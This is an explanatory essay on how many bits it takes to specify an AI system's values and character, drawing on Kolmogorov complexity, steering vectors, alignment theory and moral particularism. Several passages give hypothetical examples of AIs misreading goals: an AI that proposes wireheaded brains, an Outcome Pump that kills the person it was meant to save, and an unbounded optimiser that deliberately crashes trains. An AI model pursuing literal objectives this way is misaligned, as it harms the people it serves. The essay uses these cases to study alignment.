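# How much information it takes to specify an AI system's values and character

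## What does it mean to measure the information in an AI's values?

The information in an AI system's values is the number of bits that someone must supply to make the system behave according to those values. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, and eight bits make a byte. The number depends heavily on the starting point. A programmer who starts from a language model trained on a large part of the internet has to supply much less information than one who starts from an empty computer.

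Philosophers and alignment theorists, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people want, have long argued that human values are too complex to state briefly. Engineers routinely change how a language model behaves with files that are tiny compared with the model. To compare the complexity of human values with the size of these files, we need to measure both in the same unit.

### From text predictor to assistant

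A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its weights, or parameters) that turns a stretch of text into probabilities for the next "token", a word or word fragment. Developers first train it only to make these predictions, on an enormous collection of documents, which produces a pretrained model. To predict what a person in a story or a web forum will write next, the network needs some working model of that person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) therefore compares it to an author who has to work out the psychology of many characters. In post-training, developers train the network further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting the weights until the Assistant's replies are closer to the ones they want. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual methods as imitation of curated conversations,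 reinforcement learning from human feedback, and training against a written specification. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family whose pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days to train, including roughly nine days of post-training.

An AI system's values are what its choices, including its refusals, consistently favour or avoid. This definition is based on behaviour and leaves open whether the network wants anything. Character, or persona, is a broader term for a consistent pattern of traits, values and manner across many tasks. Marks and colleagues attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as a character in the text, but are more wary of attributing them to the network that generates the text. Developers can also train character directly. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*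 defines character training as post-training meant to put traits, values and manner into the weights, so that they form a stable basis for every conversation.

### Description length

The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest computer program that prints the object and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of a row of 10,000 ones. A one-line loop prints it, and the program needs only a small fixed amount of code plus the number 10,000, which takes about 14 bits. A similarly short program prints the first million digits of π, although they look random. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. Most strings are like this, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than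 one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

The choice of programming language can change an object's measured complexity, but only by a bounded amount, because a program in one language can include a translator for another, and the translator's length does not depend on the object. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that stating only that "this object has complexity b" does not mean much. The translator's length is negligible for objects of many gigabytes, but it can be as large as the thing being measured for descriptions of a few kilobytes, so figures of that size are meaningful only when the conventions behind them are stated.

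The conditional description length of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it from a given input, not counting the input itself. The second edition of a textbook might take a million bytes to describe on its own, but a few thousand given the first edition.

No program can compute description length in general. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a short search that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose description length is at least a billion bits. The search would be far shorter than a billion bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. It is still possible to find an upper limit. Any program that prints a string shows that the string's description length is no greater than the length of that program, and a zip file does this for its contents. But there is no general way to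 prove that no shorter program exists.

### From strings to behaviour

A system's values are a pattern of behaviour over an open-ended range of situations, so the definition has to change. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supply a suitable version. A task T consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a rule that scores each output. A program's score on T is its average over the distribution. For a required score d, which sets the fidelity, and a model M:

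C(T at d) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least d on T

C(T at d, given M) = the same length when the program may use M's weights for free

Their running example is grade-school mathematics at 90% accuracy. A program written from scratch would have to handle both English and arithmetic, but one that can use a language model starts with most of that ability. To apply the definition to values, one could use requests as the inputs and score each reply on whether it helps, warns or refuses as some standard requires. The result is only as good as the scoring rule. Checking whether a system refuses to give weapons recipes measures much less than checking its conduct over months of independent work.

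The definition includes fidelity because nobody needs an exact copy of a behaviour. Rate-distortion theory is based on the same idea and studies how many bits an approximate copy requires. *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity* applies the theory to individual objects. Raising the required fidelity d can never lower C, because any program that scores 95% also scores at least 90%.

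The conditional and unconditional quantities constrain each other:

C(T at d, given M) ≤ C(T at d) ≤ C(T at d, given M) + K(M) + a constant

Here K(M) is the description length of the model's weights. The left-hand inequality holds because a program can always ignore the model. The right-hand one holds because a programmer without the model can write its weights into the program, adding K(M) to the program's length. This can make the program enormous, since 32 billion weights at 16 bits each take up 64 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information that a model contains about a task as the difference C(T at d) − C(T at d, given M). They could not measure this difference because it is hard to find good short programs for such tasks without a model.

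Both versions of C are uncomputable. If the task is to print one particular string, C is the description length of that string, so a general method for computing C would also compute description length. This holds even when the program can use a file of weights that doesn't count towards its length. In every experiment, researchers therefore build a program that works and report its length as an upper bound. A result of 10 kilobytes means that 10 kilobytes are enough. Experiments can show that a behaviour takes little information to specify given a model, but a failed search for a short program is only weak evidence that the behaviour takes a lot.

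The measurement also depends on what researchers choose to count. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat the programming language Python and all its libraries as part of the machine, so they count only the script and its data. The scripts alone take between 2,080 and 8,376 bits. They also don't count the search that produced the program, so an adapter that took days of computing and a large data set to train adds only its own final size.

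### Adapters, activations and steering vectors

Most of a network's weights sit in matrices, or tables of numbers. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set, normally changes all of them. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that leaves each original matrix unchanged and trains two thin matrices alongside it. The method adds the product of the thin matrices, called a low-rank adapter, to the original. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in the first thin matrix, which equals the number of rows in the second. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. *BaLoRA* (2026) notes that developers can merge the adapter into the original weights after training, so the model runs as fast as it did before.

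Activations are the numbers a network computes internally while processing text. At each layer, every token has its own list of activations, which is 5,120 numbers long in the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) summarises research reporting that many broad behaviours, including refusal and truthfulness, correspond to roughly straight directions in the space of these lists.

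A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to a model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. To make one, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over a model's replies as its ordinary Assistant, then subtracted the average over its replies in many other roles. Adding this vector at a middle layer, at every token, pushes the model towards the Assistant, and subtracting it pushes the model away. A rank-one adapter also adds a single fixed direction, but by an amount that varies with the input. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) makes this point about image generators.

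### Five ways of being small

Research papers report how small a change is in several units. A change may involve only a thousand examples, a rank of one, or a single direction, but none of these figures is in bits.

| Quantity | What it counts | How it converts to bits |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Items in a training set | Add up how poorly the model predicts each item |
| Trained parameters | Numbers that training may change | At most the storage size, often 16 bits each |
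| Rank | Column-and-row pairs in an adapter | Each pair has as many numbers as the matrix has rows and columns together |
| Dimensions | Independent directions of variation | One full vector per direction, plus a position along each |
| Bits | Yes-or-no choices | The common unit |

A steering vector for the larger Olmo 3 is a single direction, but it consists of 5,120 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take 81,920 bits, or about 10 kilobytes. A rank-one adapter on a square matrix of the same width has 10,240 numbers and takes 20 kilobytes. A rank-one adapter covering 200 such matrices takes 4 megabytes.

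These are storage sizes, and the amount of information that affects the model's behaviour may be much smaller. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) reports an experiment on GPT-2-XL, an older model with 1,600 numbers per activation, using a vector that steers the model's output towards weddings. On one prompt, adding only the vector's first 1,120 components produced more talk of weddings than adding all 1,600. A vector may also have a description shorter than itself. A program containing Lu and colleagues' role prompts and questions, with instructions to average and subtract, could rebuild their vector without storing any of its components.

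The gap between storage and information is wide for adapters as well. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much generalisable information training puts into each parameter. Adapters began to do worse than full fine-tuning once this amount passed a threshold. The threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter when training drew out an ability the model already had, and about one bit or more when it taught a new one. No theory yet explains these values, but both are far below the 16 bits that each parameter occupies on disk.

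A model's predictions determine how many bits it takes to transmit an example. A token to which the model gives a probability of one in eight takes three bits, and a token it predicts with near certainty takes almost none. Donoway and colleagues describe two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions. Both train their copies on each answer as it arrives, so Bob ends up with Alice's trained model without receiving any weights. The compressed answers are therefore a description of the new model. A thousand answers of 200 tokens each, at one bit per token, would make a description of 25 kilobytes.

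A few examples can convey many bits of information. If 1,024 rules are equally plausible and one example eliminates all but one of them, uncertainty about the rule falls by ten bits, even if the example supplies only a yes-or-no answer. On average, though, a yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, and it conveys ten only when the learner had given that answer a 1-in-1,024 chance.

Counting dimensions is misleading in a different way, because the count leaves out the information needed to specify the directions themselves. Suppose that characters differ along ten directions. If both parties already have the directions, specifying a character takes 80 bits, eight for its position along each direction. Storing the ten directions, at 5,120 numbers apiece, takes about 100 kilobytes.

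### Describing and selecting

A library with about a million books needs catalogue numbers only 20 bits long, because 20 yes-or-no choices are enough to tell a million items apart. A reader in the library can use the number to find a particular novel, but the number is useless to someone without access to the library, because it doesn't contain the text. So the novel's description length is around 20 bits given the library, but starting from nothing it is the length of the compressed text, which could easily be a million bits.

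A steering vector or a short prompt can be a very small file and still produce an elaborate character, if the pretrained model learned the makings of that character from its training text. The file only has to select the character from what the model has already learned. The dispute over whether such files are evidence against the complexity of human values is largely about this difference between selecting a thing and describing it.

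Selection works only for personas the model can already simulate. For any other persona, the shortest description may be the nearest available persona plus a list of corrections. The list gets longer the more the two personas differ and the more closely the target must be matched. Marks and colleagues describe post-training as doing both, since it elicits a persona that the model can already simulate and then refines it. Some personas also take fewer bits to select than others. An efficient code gives its shortest labels to the most likely items, so a patient, well-informed adviser, a familiar figure in the training text, should take fewer bits to select than a kind of character nobody has written about.

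## Why do some thinkers hold that human values cannot be stated briefly?

Alignment theorists and moral philosophers have both argued that no short statement captures what people value. The alignment theorists hold that a complete description exists but is long, while some of the philosophers hold that no set of rules would be complete, however long it was.

### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, argues from an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a chosen outcome happens. It has no mind and doesn't understand English. The owner's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the owner scans a photograph of her and sets the device to favour futures in which she is farther from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body out of the building, which satisfies the request. If the owner adds a rule against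 explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Each new rule rules out one bad outcome but leaves others possible, because the owner has never specified that she should survive in good health, or what the device may sacrifice to save her.

Yudkowsky treats the missing criteria as finite, because a brain is finite and so some finite message describes every judgement its owner would make. He argues that this message is long, and that a wish is safe only if it includes all of it. In a note added in May 2024, he explains that the essay is about what a powerful AI would have to want, and that he was not claiming such an AI would struggle to predict or understand what people value.

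### The exact condition

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article from an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, holds that an AI's preferences must contain a large amount of data, in the sense of description length, if programmers want it to do the right things "without further looking at humans". Such an AI has to be complete when they finish it, because it can't learn more later by observing people or asking for advice.

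The condition rules out what the article calls "meta" solutions, in which programmers supply a procedure for finding out what people want. An instruction to work out what humanity would want on reflection, and then do it, might be short. But according to Arbital, nobody yet knows a simple rule for deriving people's true values from observations of them. Yudkowsky favours the indirect route. His *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a shortened version of "Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", recommends that designers have an AI learn human values in detail and then refine them by reflection.

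The article also limits the thesis to programs that someone could run. A tiny program might, in principle, find human-like values by simulating entire evolutionary histories and discarding billions of intelligent species until one resembled humanity. If such a program exists, the description length of human values is technically small, because the definition sets no limit on running time. Arbital excludes such a program because it would need far too much computation and would wrong the simulated beings. The thesis therefore concerns descriptions that people could find and use, which may be much longer than the shortest program.

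### Frankena's list

The main evidence that the description is long is a list by the philosopher William Frankena, whose book *Ethics* Yudkowsky cites. Frankena listed things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake. They include life, consciousness, health, pleasure, truth, wisdom, beauty, virtue, love, friendship, justice, freedom, peace, achievement, novelty and a good reputation. An encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, notes that the list ends with "etc.", so it may leave out a great many values.

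The list is only about 80 words long. It can be so short because an English speaker already knows roughly what counts as friendship or achievement, and a programmer starting from nothing would have to write that knowledge out.

Arbital illustrates the problem through a conversation in which programmers try to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it suggests a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person in a convincing virtual world. The programmers explain that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each of the programmers' answers adds a fact that their earlier answers didn't imply. The article compares defining worthwhile happiness to writing a rule by hand for recognising cats in pictures.

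### Deriving some values from others

A long list of values may still have a short description if most of the items follow from a few. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that many of them do. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. He infers this from other things that the cousin presumably cares about, such as his health. His formula for the value of an outcome o is:

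V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every other outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is how much the person values o in itself, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of x. Suppose Miriam values catching flu at −100 and avoiding it at 0, and believes a vaccine cuts her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine raises her expected value from −20 to −5, so being vaccinated is worth 15 to her, and this doesn't have to be listed as a separate value.

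This compression explains how people can predict each other's attitudes to catastrophes that have never happened, but it only removes things that people want as a means to something else. It leaves the r(o) terms, which are exactly what Frankena meant his list to contain.

Arbital argues that attempts to derive the values on Frankena's list from each other tend to fail once an AI has enough options. A little more freedom often makes people happier, so a weak AI that cared only about happiness might promote freedom. A powerful one could produce more happiness by creating a vast number of brains fixed at maximum happiness, and it would then have no reason to promote freedom.

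An observer also can't infer a person's basic values from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an explanation of behaviour into a reward function (what the person wants) and a planner (how the person turns wants into actions). Someone who pursues a goal competently behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does the worst thing for it. The two explanations are about equally complex, so an observer can't choose between them by preferring the simpler one.

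Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that any explanation of a person's behaviour that fits human ideas of rationality takes a lot of information to specify, even when the behaviour is given, because it depends on many separate choices, such as which actions to count as mistakes. This claim about conditional description length is stronger than the claim that values take many bits to describe when nothing is given. They argue for it but don't measure how much information is needed.

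### Could one short principle be enough?

Classical utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of happiness minus suffering. Jeremy Bentham defended a version of this view, which can be stated in one sentence. On this view, the other items on Frankena's list matter only through their effect on happiness.

The standard answer, as in Arbital's dialogue, is that a full statement of utilitarianism would be long, mostly because it would have to define "happiness". However, a committed utilitarian can reject some of the corrections in that dialogue. If only pleasure matters, there is nothing wrong with a brain that has a wire in its pleasure centre, and a programmer who objects is adding a value that utilitarians don't recognise. The utilitarian would still have to specify which physical processes are pleasure, how intense each one is, and how to compare one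 being's pleasure with another's. No one can write that program today, and no one knows whether pleasure has a simple physical basis that might make it short. The standard answer therefore shows that the utilitarian sentence is incomplete, but not that the complete version would be long.

Arbital also gives a general reason to distrust short principles. Most strings can't be compressed much, so an attempt to reduce a large body of information to a few lines will usually fail. But that holds for strings chosen at random, and human values may be more like the digits of π, which look random but can be generated by a short program.

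A better argument comes from evolution. A LessWrong entry describes the hypothesis that natural selection turned various pressures on our ancestors into separate psychological drives, which now operate without reference to reproduction. If so, there is little reason to expect one formula behind them all. This argument concerns what people actually want, and the same entry acknowledges that perhaps only some of those wants matter morally, and that these could form a manageable set. Arbital acknowledges that the question can't be settled without a theory of what moral claims are about. If the values that count are the ones people would endorse after long reflection, the list might become shorter or longer.

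### Fragility

Complexity refers to how long a description of human values must be, and fragility refers to how much value is lost when part of that description is missing. LessWrong compares values to a telephone number: dialling nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. Arbital suggests that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition of worthwhile happiness might achieve none of the value, rather than 95% of it.

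Fragility and a long description can each occur without the other. A ten-digit telephone number is fragile but takes only about 33 bits to specify. A photograph can take up millions of bytes and still show a recognisable face after losing a twentieth of its pixels.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) gives the best-known examples. A mind that had every human value except the desire for novelty might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but didn't care whether they corresponded to anything real, might feel that it had made a discovery or found love when it hadn't. An agent that didn't value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky isn't sure this case is possible. He says that only some omissions would destroy all value.

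*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a theorem. In its simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and people give each state a value from 0 to 1. Training guarantees that the AI's values differ from theirs on at most a fraction β of the states. The AI then optimises the world with ever greater power until the world is almost certain to end up in the state the AI values most. If people regard no state as perfect, an AI that meets the guarantee can still be catastrophic whenever β is at least one divided by the number of states, which allows a single error. The AI can give the worst state a value of 1 and agree with people about every other state.

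One example is a railway junction where an AI controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last of these causes a crash. The AI agrees about the first three settings but values the crash at 1.0, so it crashes the trains. Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and an AI that was wrong about only one of them could still choose the worst. The AI's values can be less accurate if people regard some settings as perfect, because it would then choose the worst setting only if it were wrong about that setting and all the perfect ones.

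The theorem proves that such an error is possible, but not that training is likely to produce it. The proof relies on one very large mistake at the worst possible point and an AI that optimises without limit. Cross and colleagues take their results as a reason to limit optimisation, for instance with "quantilizers", which pick an action from some top fraction of the options instead of always choosing the best one.

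### Is a small mistake enough to ruin everything?

The telephone comparison assumes that every part of the description matters equally. That is true of a telephone number, because neighbouring numbers belong to unrelated people. But most practical knowledge, such as medicine or parenting, has a core of essential facts, and the rest is mostly refinements and unusual cases. Parents who get one piece of advice in a hundred wrong usually raise healthy children. However, a doctor who had memorised nearly all of medicine but thought that strychnine cured colds would be dangerous, so the share of facts someone gets right isn't a reliable measure of safety.

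Critics also doubt that real systems would make the mistakes in Yudkowsky's examples. In each example an entire value is missing, as might happen if a person wrote a list from memory. Someone describing a face in words could easily forget the nostrils, but a program trained on thousands of photographs would rarely produce a face without them. Defenders of the fragility argument answer that ordinary outputs are the wrong test, because a powerful AI would search for extremes. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a neural network, for example, they often get noise and strange patterns. The damage from a flawed description also depends on whether people can notice the problem and correct the system before it controls most important decisions.

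*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile while someone is defining them and fairly robust afterwards. Suppose U scores every possible world correctly, and someone adds an irrelevant score W between 0 and 1. An AI that maximises U + W will lose at most one unit of U, because if it lost more, the world that is best by U would have a higher total and the AI would have chosen it. One unit is trivial if U runs into the thousands. Leaving a component out of U is a different kind of error, because a small change to the text of the definition can change the scores hugely. Even then, the missing thing won't always disappear. A commenter on the essay points out that modern economies produce a great deal of carbon dioxide without aiming to.

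The dispute affects how many bits a description needs. If values are fragile, only a nearly perfect description is acceptable. But if most of the detail is secondary, a much shorter description could lead to a good result, even though an exact description would be very long.

### Virtue without rules

Moral philosophers argued against short statements of value long before alignment theory existed. John McDowell's "Virtue and Reason" (1979) develops Aristotle's view that moral generalisations hold only for the most part. On McDowell's account, a kind person is reliably sensitive to what a situation requires. If that person wrote down everything they know about kindness as a set of rules, however carefully, applying the rules mechanically would in some cases give an answer they find wrong. This could happen even if they hadn't changed their mind, because their understanding never took the form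 of a rule.

McDowell expects readers to object that consistent judgement must follow a rule that someone could state. He replies with Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. Even someone continuing the series 2, 4, 6 relies on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, because a learner could misunderstand any written instruction.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. It argues that people rely on many values they aren't aware of. Even when they know their criteria, they have to decide how much weight to give each one and whether to simply add up the scores. It concludes that in practice no algorithm could precisely and objectively calculate the value of every option. The premises don't support a conclusion that strong, because face-recognition programs exist even though people can't state the rules by which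 they recognise a friend's face.

Jonathan Dancy's particularism is more radical. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), he argues that moral thought doesn't depend on principles at all. His main argument is that a consideration can count in favour of an act in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. For example, the fact that I borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but it may be no reason at all if I learn that you stole the book from a library.

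This dependence on context doesn't by itself make a description long. When a corridor light has a switch at each end, for example, moving one switch up turns the light on or off depending on the position of the other. Yet one short rule covers every case: the light is on when the switches are in different positions. To rule out a short description, particularists need the stronger claim that moral considerations combine in ways that follow no manageable pattern.

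### What learning implies

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenge the stronger claim that the acts people call right have nothing in common in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). People learn words such as "right" and "fair" from a finite number of examples, then apply them to new cases in ways other speakers can understand. If the acts that people call right had nothing in common, the examples would not help a learner with the next case, so there must be a pattern to learn.

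This is in effect an argument about compression. Recording 10,000 yes-or-no moral verdicts that follow no pattern takes 10,000 bits, and someone who has heard the first 9,000 can only guess the rest. If the verdicts do follow a pattern, a learner might give each prediction a probability of 95% and be right 95% of the time. An efficient code based on those predictions would then take about 0.29 bits per verdict on average, or roughly 2,900 bits in total. The description must also include the program that makes the predictions, but the program's length is fixed, so with enough verdicts the program and the coded verdicts together will be shorter than the full list.

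Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument doesn't show that the program is short. A child who learns the word "fair" already has a human brain, including whatever evolution has built into it, and a complete description would have to include the parts that the child uses. They make a strong case that there is a pattern, which is compatible with Yudkowsky's view that the description is finite but long.

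Particularists have two main answers. Following McDowell, they can accept that there is a pattern but deny that anyone could describe it in non-moral terms. Cruel acts, for example, may have nothing in common that an observer could recognize without sharing our moral outlook. Others compare moral learning to how children learn the word "game". Chess, football and patience share no single defining feature, and children learn the word from overlapping similarities between examples.

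Jackson, Pettit and Smith can reply that overlapping similarities are also a pattern. If a neural network learned to sort acts as people do, its weights would be a finite description of how it sorts them, even if no person could state that description as a principle. A follower of McDowell could accept this but object that the network would copy people's moral mistakes along with their insights, and that only someone who already understood morality could tell them apart.

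## How many bytes would a description of human values take?

Nobody has measured the description length of human values, but several writers have estimated it or given an upper bound. Most of their figures fall between about 100 megabytes and a terabyte. Much of the spread comes from different assumptions about how much computation can be used to unpack the description and how much its reader already knows.

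### The genome as a ceiling

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole sequence takes 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. *Lost in translation* compares this with the contents of an old compact disc. Any values that people inherit through their genes have to fit in that space, along with the instructions for building the body.

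The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that listing the connections in the human cortex would take at least 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, which is about 160,000 times the size of the genome. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argues that the genome must instead contain rules for growing the connections. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a few words long, but it specifies a grid of any size.

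Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much a compact set of rules can achieve. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and a second network, with about 2,000 weights, to generate the weights of the first. The generated network recognised 94% of digits before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one. A generator with about 600 weights produced a network that recognised 79%.

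Unpacking a human being from its genome would take far more computation. Dearnaley's *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* describes how a program could, in principle, get from genes to values. It would need the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to support a society, some biochemistry and a few facts about the Earth, which together might come to 10 gigabytes. It would then simulate human bodies in molecular detail, simulate whole societies, and study the simulated people to work out what they value.

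The genome is therefore an upper limit on the description length of inborn values only if the reader has practically unlimited computing power. Such a reader might not even need the genome. A commenter on *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an essay on whether an AI could learn human values, argues that a few bits would be enough with infinite computation, since simple physical laws ultimately produced both our brains and our experiences. That estimate is probably too low, because a program that simulated the universe from those laws would also have to specify where in it to find us. For a reader with a realistic computer, the shortest usable description of inborn values could instead be longer than 775 megabytes.

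One response is to include running time in the measure, but there is more than one way to do it. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss two:

Kt = program length + the logarithm of the running time

KT = program length + the running time

Suppose that simulating humanity took 10^50 steps. Kt would add only about 166 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10^50) to the length of the program, so the simulation would still count as a short description. KT would add 10^50 bits, which would rule it out. A claim about the length of a description of human values "under realistic limits on computation" is therefore incomplete without a rule for converting computation steps into bits.

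### What people learn after birth

The genome also leaves out history and culture, as Dearnaley acknowledges. In Zador's example of what animals inherit and what they learn, young rats have an inborn tendency to form mental maps of their surroundings, but each rat has to learn its own maps. People may acquire many of their values in a similar way.

In *The big picture of alignment talk part 1*, Wentworth makes a related distinction between human values and their "generators". The generators take in a lot of information from the world and produce a person's values from it, so they could be simple even if the values are complex. If developers knew the generators, they could give an AI experiences like those of a person growing up, and it should arrive at values within the normal human range for that environment.

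Commenters on the talk doubt that the generators are as small as this suggests. People in the Stone Age had different values from people today, although genes can explain little of the change. Genes that do nothing in the brain may also matter, since thyroid disorders, for example, affect people's moods and therefore the values they express. Dearnaley thinks the genome figure might be ten or a hundred times too high, because much of our DNA probably has little effect. But nobody yet knows which parts of the genome a description of inborn values could leave out.

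### Books about looking after people

For the main estimate, Dearnaley sets the simulation aside and considers how much information about people an AI only slightly more capable than a human would need before we could reasonably trust it with a task such as curing cancer. This is a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation meant to be right to within a factor of ten or so, and it relies on three comparisons.

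| Comparison | Material | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a child | A few good books (10 megabytes) make a noticeable difference, so everything parents learn might be ten times as much | 100 megabytes |
| Keeping a zoo animal | Ten 1,000-page books on zookeeping and ten on veterinary medicine | 100 megabytes, or 1 gigabyte with many illustrations |
| Caring for people in general | A hundred 1,000-page books on each of a hundred subjects, such as medicine, ergonomics and sociology | 100 gigabytes, or 1 terabyte with many illustrations |

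Dearnaley estimates that a description of human values would take 10^8 to 10^12 bytes, which would fit on a USB stick. The estimate ignores compression because it would reduce the size by less than a factor of ten.

The lower figures are for low-fidelity descriptions. Zoo animals don't have a very good life, and some species hardly breed in captivity. Dearnaley replies that people, unlike animals, could tell the AI what was wrong, so an AI that began at the standard of a zoo and wanted to do better would receive plenty of advice. This assumes that people can still influence the AI and that it already wants to improve, but reading a zookeeper's books on how to keep an animal healthy doesn't make someone care about the animal's health.

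Dearnaley also assumes that the AI has a future language model and a crawl of the internet, and argues that neither should count towards the total because developers will build them anyway. The language model replaces parents' inborn ability to imagine how another person will react. It can answer questions such as how happy a person would be in certain conditions, or imitate the replies on a parenting forum.

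The estimate is therefore not a description length starting from nothing, and it is probably much too high as a conditional description length, because an AI that has a language model and a copy of the internet already has most of what the books contain. Dearnaley suggests that developers could replace much of the text with a bibliography and a program connecting the books' concepts to the AI's own. In a catalogue of 100 million books, each book needs a 27-bit number, so a list of all 10,000 books in the table's last row would take about 34 kilobytes. The connecting program might be the hard part, and its size is unknown.

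Existing language models provide another upper bound. A commenter on the bottleneck essay observes that a model with eight billion weights takes up 8 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, and that such models contain a decent approximation of what people mean by goodness, along with much unrelated knowledge. Unlike a simulation of humanity, these models run on ordinary hardware. But the approximation may not be accurate enough, since a model can answer most moral questions as people do and still make serious mistakes in unusual cases.

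### Do values have to be simple to be learnable?

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that an AI could learn human values from behaviour only if those values vary along a small number of dimensions. It suggests that they do, because evolution had to control behaviour through a few narrow channels that small genetic changes could adjust. On this view, people's inconsistencies are a sign that their motives have lost detail in compression, which may be encouraging for anyone trying to learn what people want.

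The numerical part of the argument uses a theorem from Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They consider a program that watches an expert and tries to do equally well without being told what the expert is trying to achieve. The reward at each moment is a weighted sum of known features. In driving, one feature might be whether the car has just hit something, and another whether it is in the right-hand lane. The program knows the features but not the weights. It averages the features over the expert's demonstrations, then looks for a way of acting that produces similar averages. It is likely to do almost as well as the expert if

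m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k / δ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the number of demonstrations, each a record of one run through the task.
- k is the number of features.
- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, between 0 and 1. A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t times as much as one now, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to looking roughly 100 steps ahead.
- ε (epsilon) is how far the program's total discounted reward may fall short of the expert's.
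- δ (delta) is the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The essay sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With γ = 0.99, ε(1 − γ) is 0.001, so the fraction in the formula is 2k × 1,000,000. For k = 10, the fraction is 20 million, and multiplying it by ln(400) (about 6.0) gives 120 million demonstrations. For k = 1,000, it is 2 billion, and multiplying it by ln(40,000) (about 10.6) gives 21 billion. The essay concludes that learning complex values this way would be hopeless, while learning simple ones might be possible.

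Abbeel and Ng prove that 21 billion demonstrations are enough, but not that a learner needs that many. In their driving simulator, which had 15 features, the program learned to imitate each of five driving styles from a single two-minute demonstration.

The essay's tolerance of ε = 0.1 is also much stricter than the stated 10%. The reward can be as high as 1 at every step, so the discounted total can reach 1/(1 − γ), or 100, and 0.1 is a thousandth of that. A tolerance of 10% of the maximum would be ε = 10, which divides both numbers of demonstrations by 10,000.

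Later work removes most of the difference in how many demonstrations simple and complex values require. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) proves a bound in which k appears only inside the logarithm, for a similar algorithm. Syed and Schapire believe the same analysis applies to Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. If the other sources of error in their theorem are negligible, 100 times as many features require less than twice as many demonstrations.

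| Bound (γ = 0.99, δ = 0.05) | k = 10 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 0.1 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Abbeel and Ng, ε = 10 | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire, ε = 0.1 | 108 million | 191 million |

All these bounds assume that the learner already has the features, so they leave out most of what a description of human values would have to contain. Ten weights at 16 bits each take only 20 bytes, but if one of the features is "people treat each other fairly", someone has to define it. Abbeel and Ng make a similar point about driving when they remark that the true reward might be the driver's "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but hard to write as a function that a program can compute.

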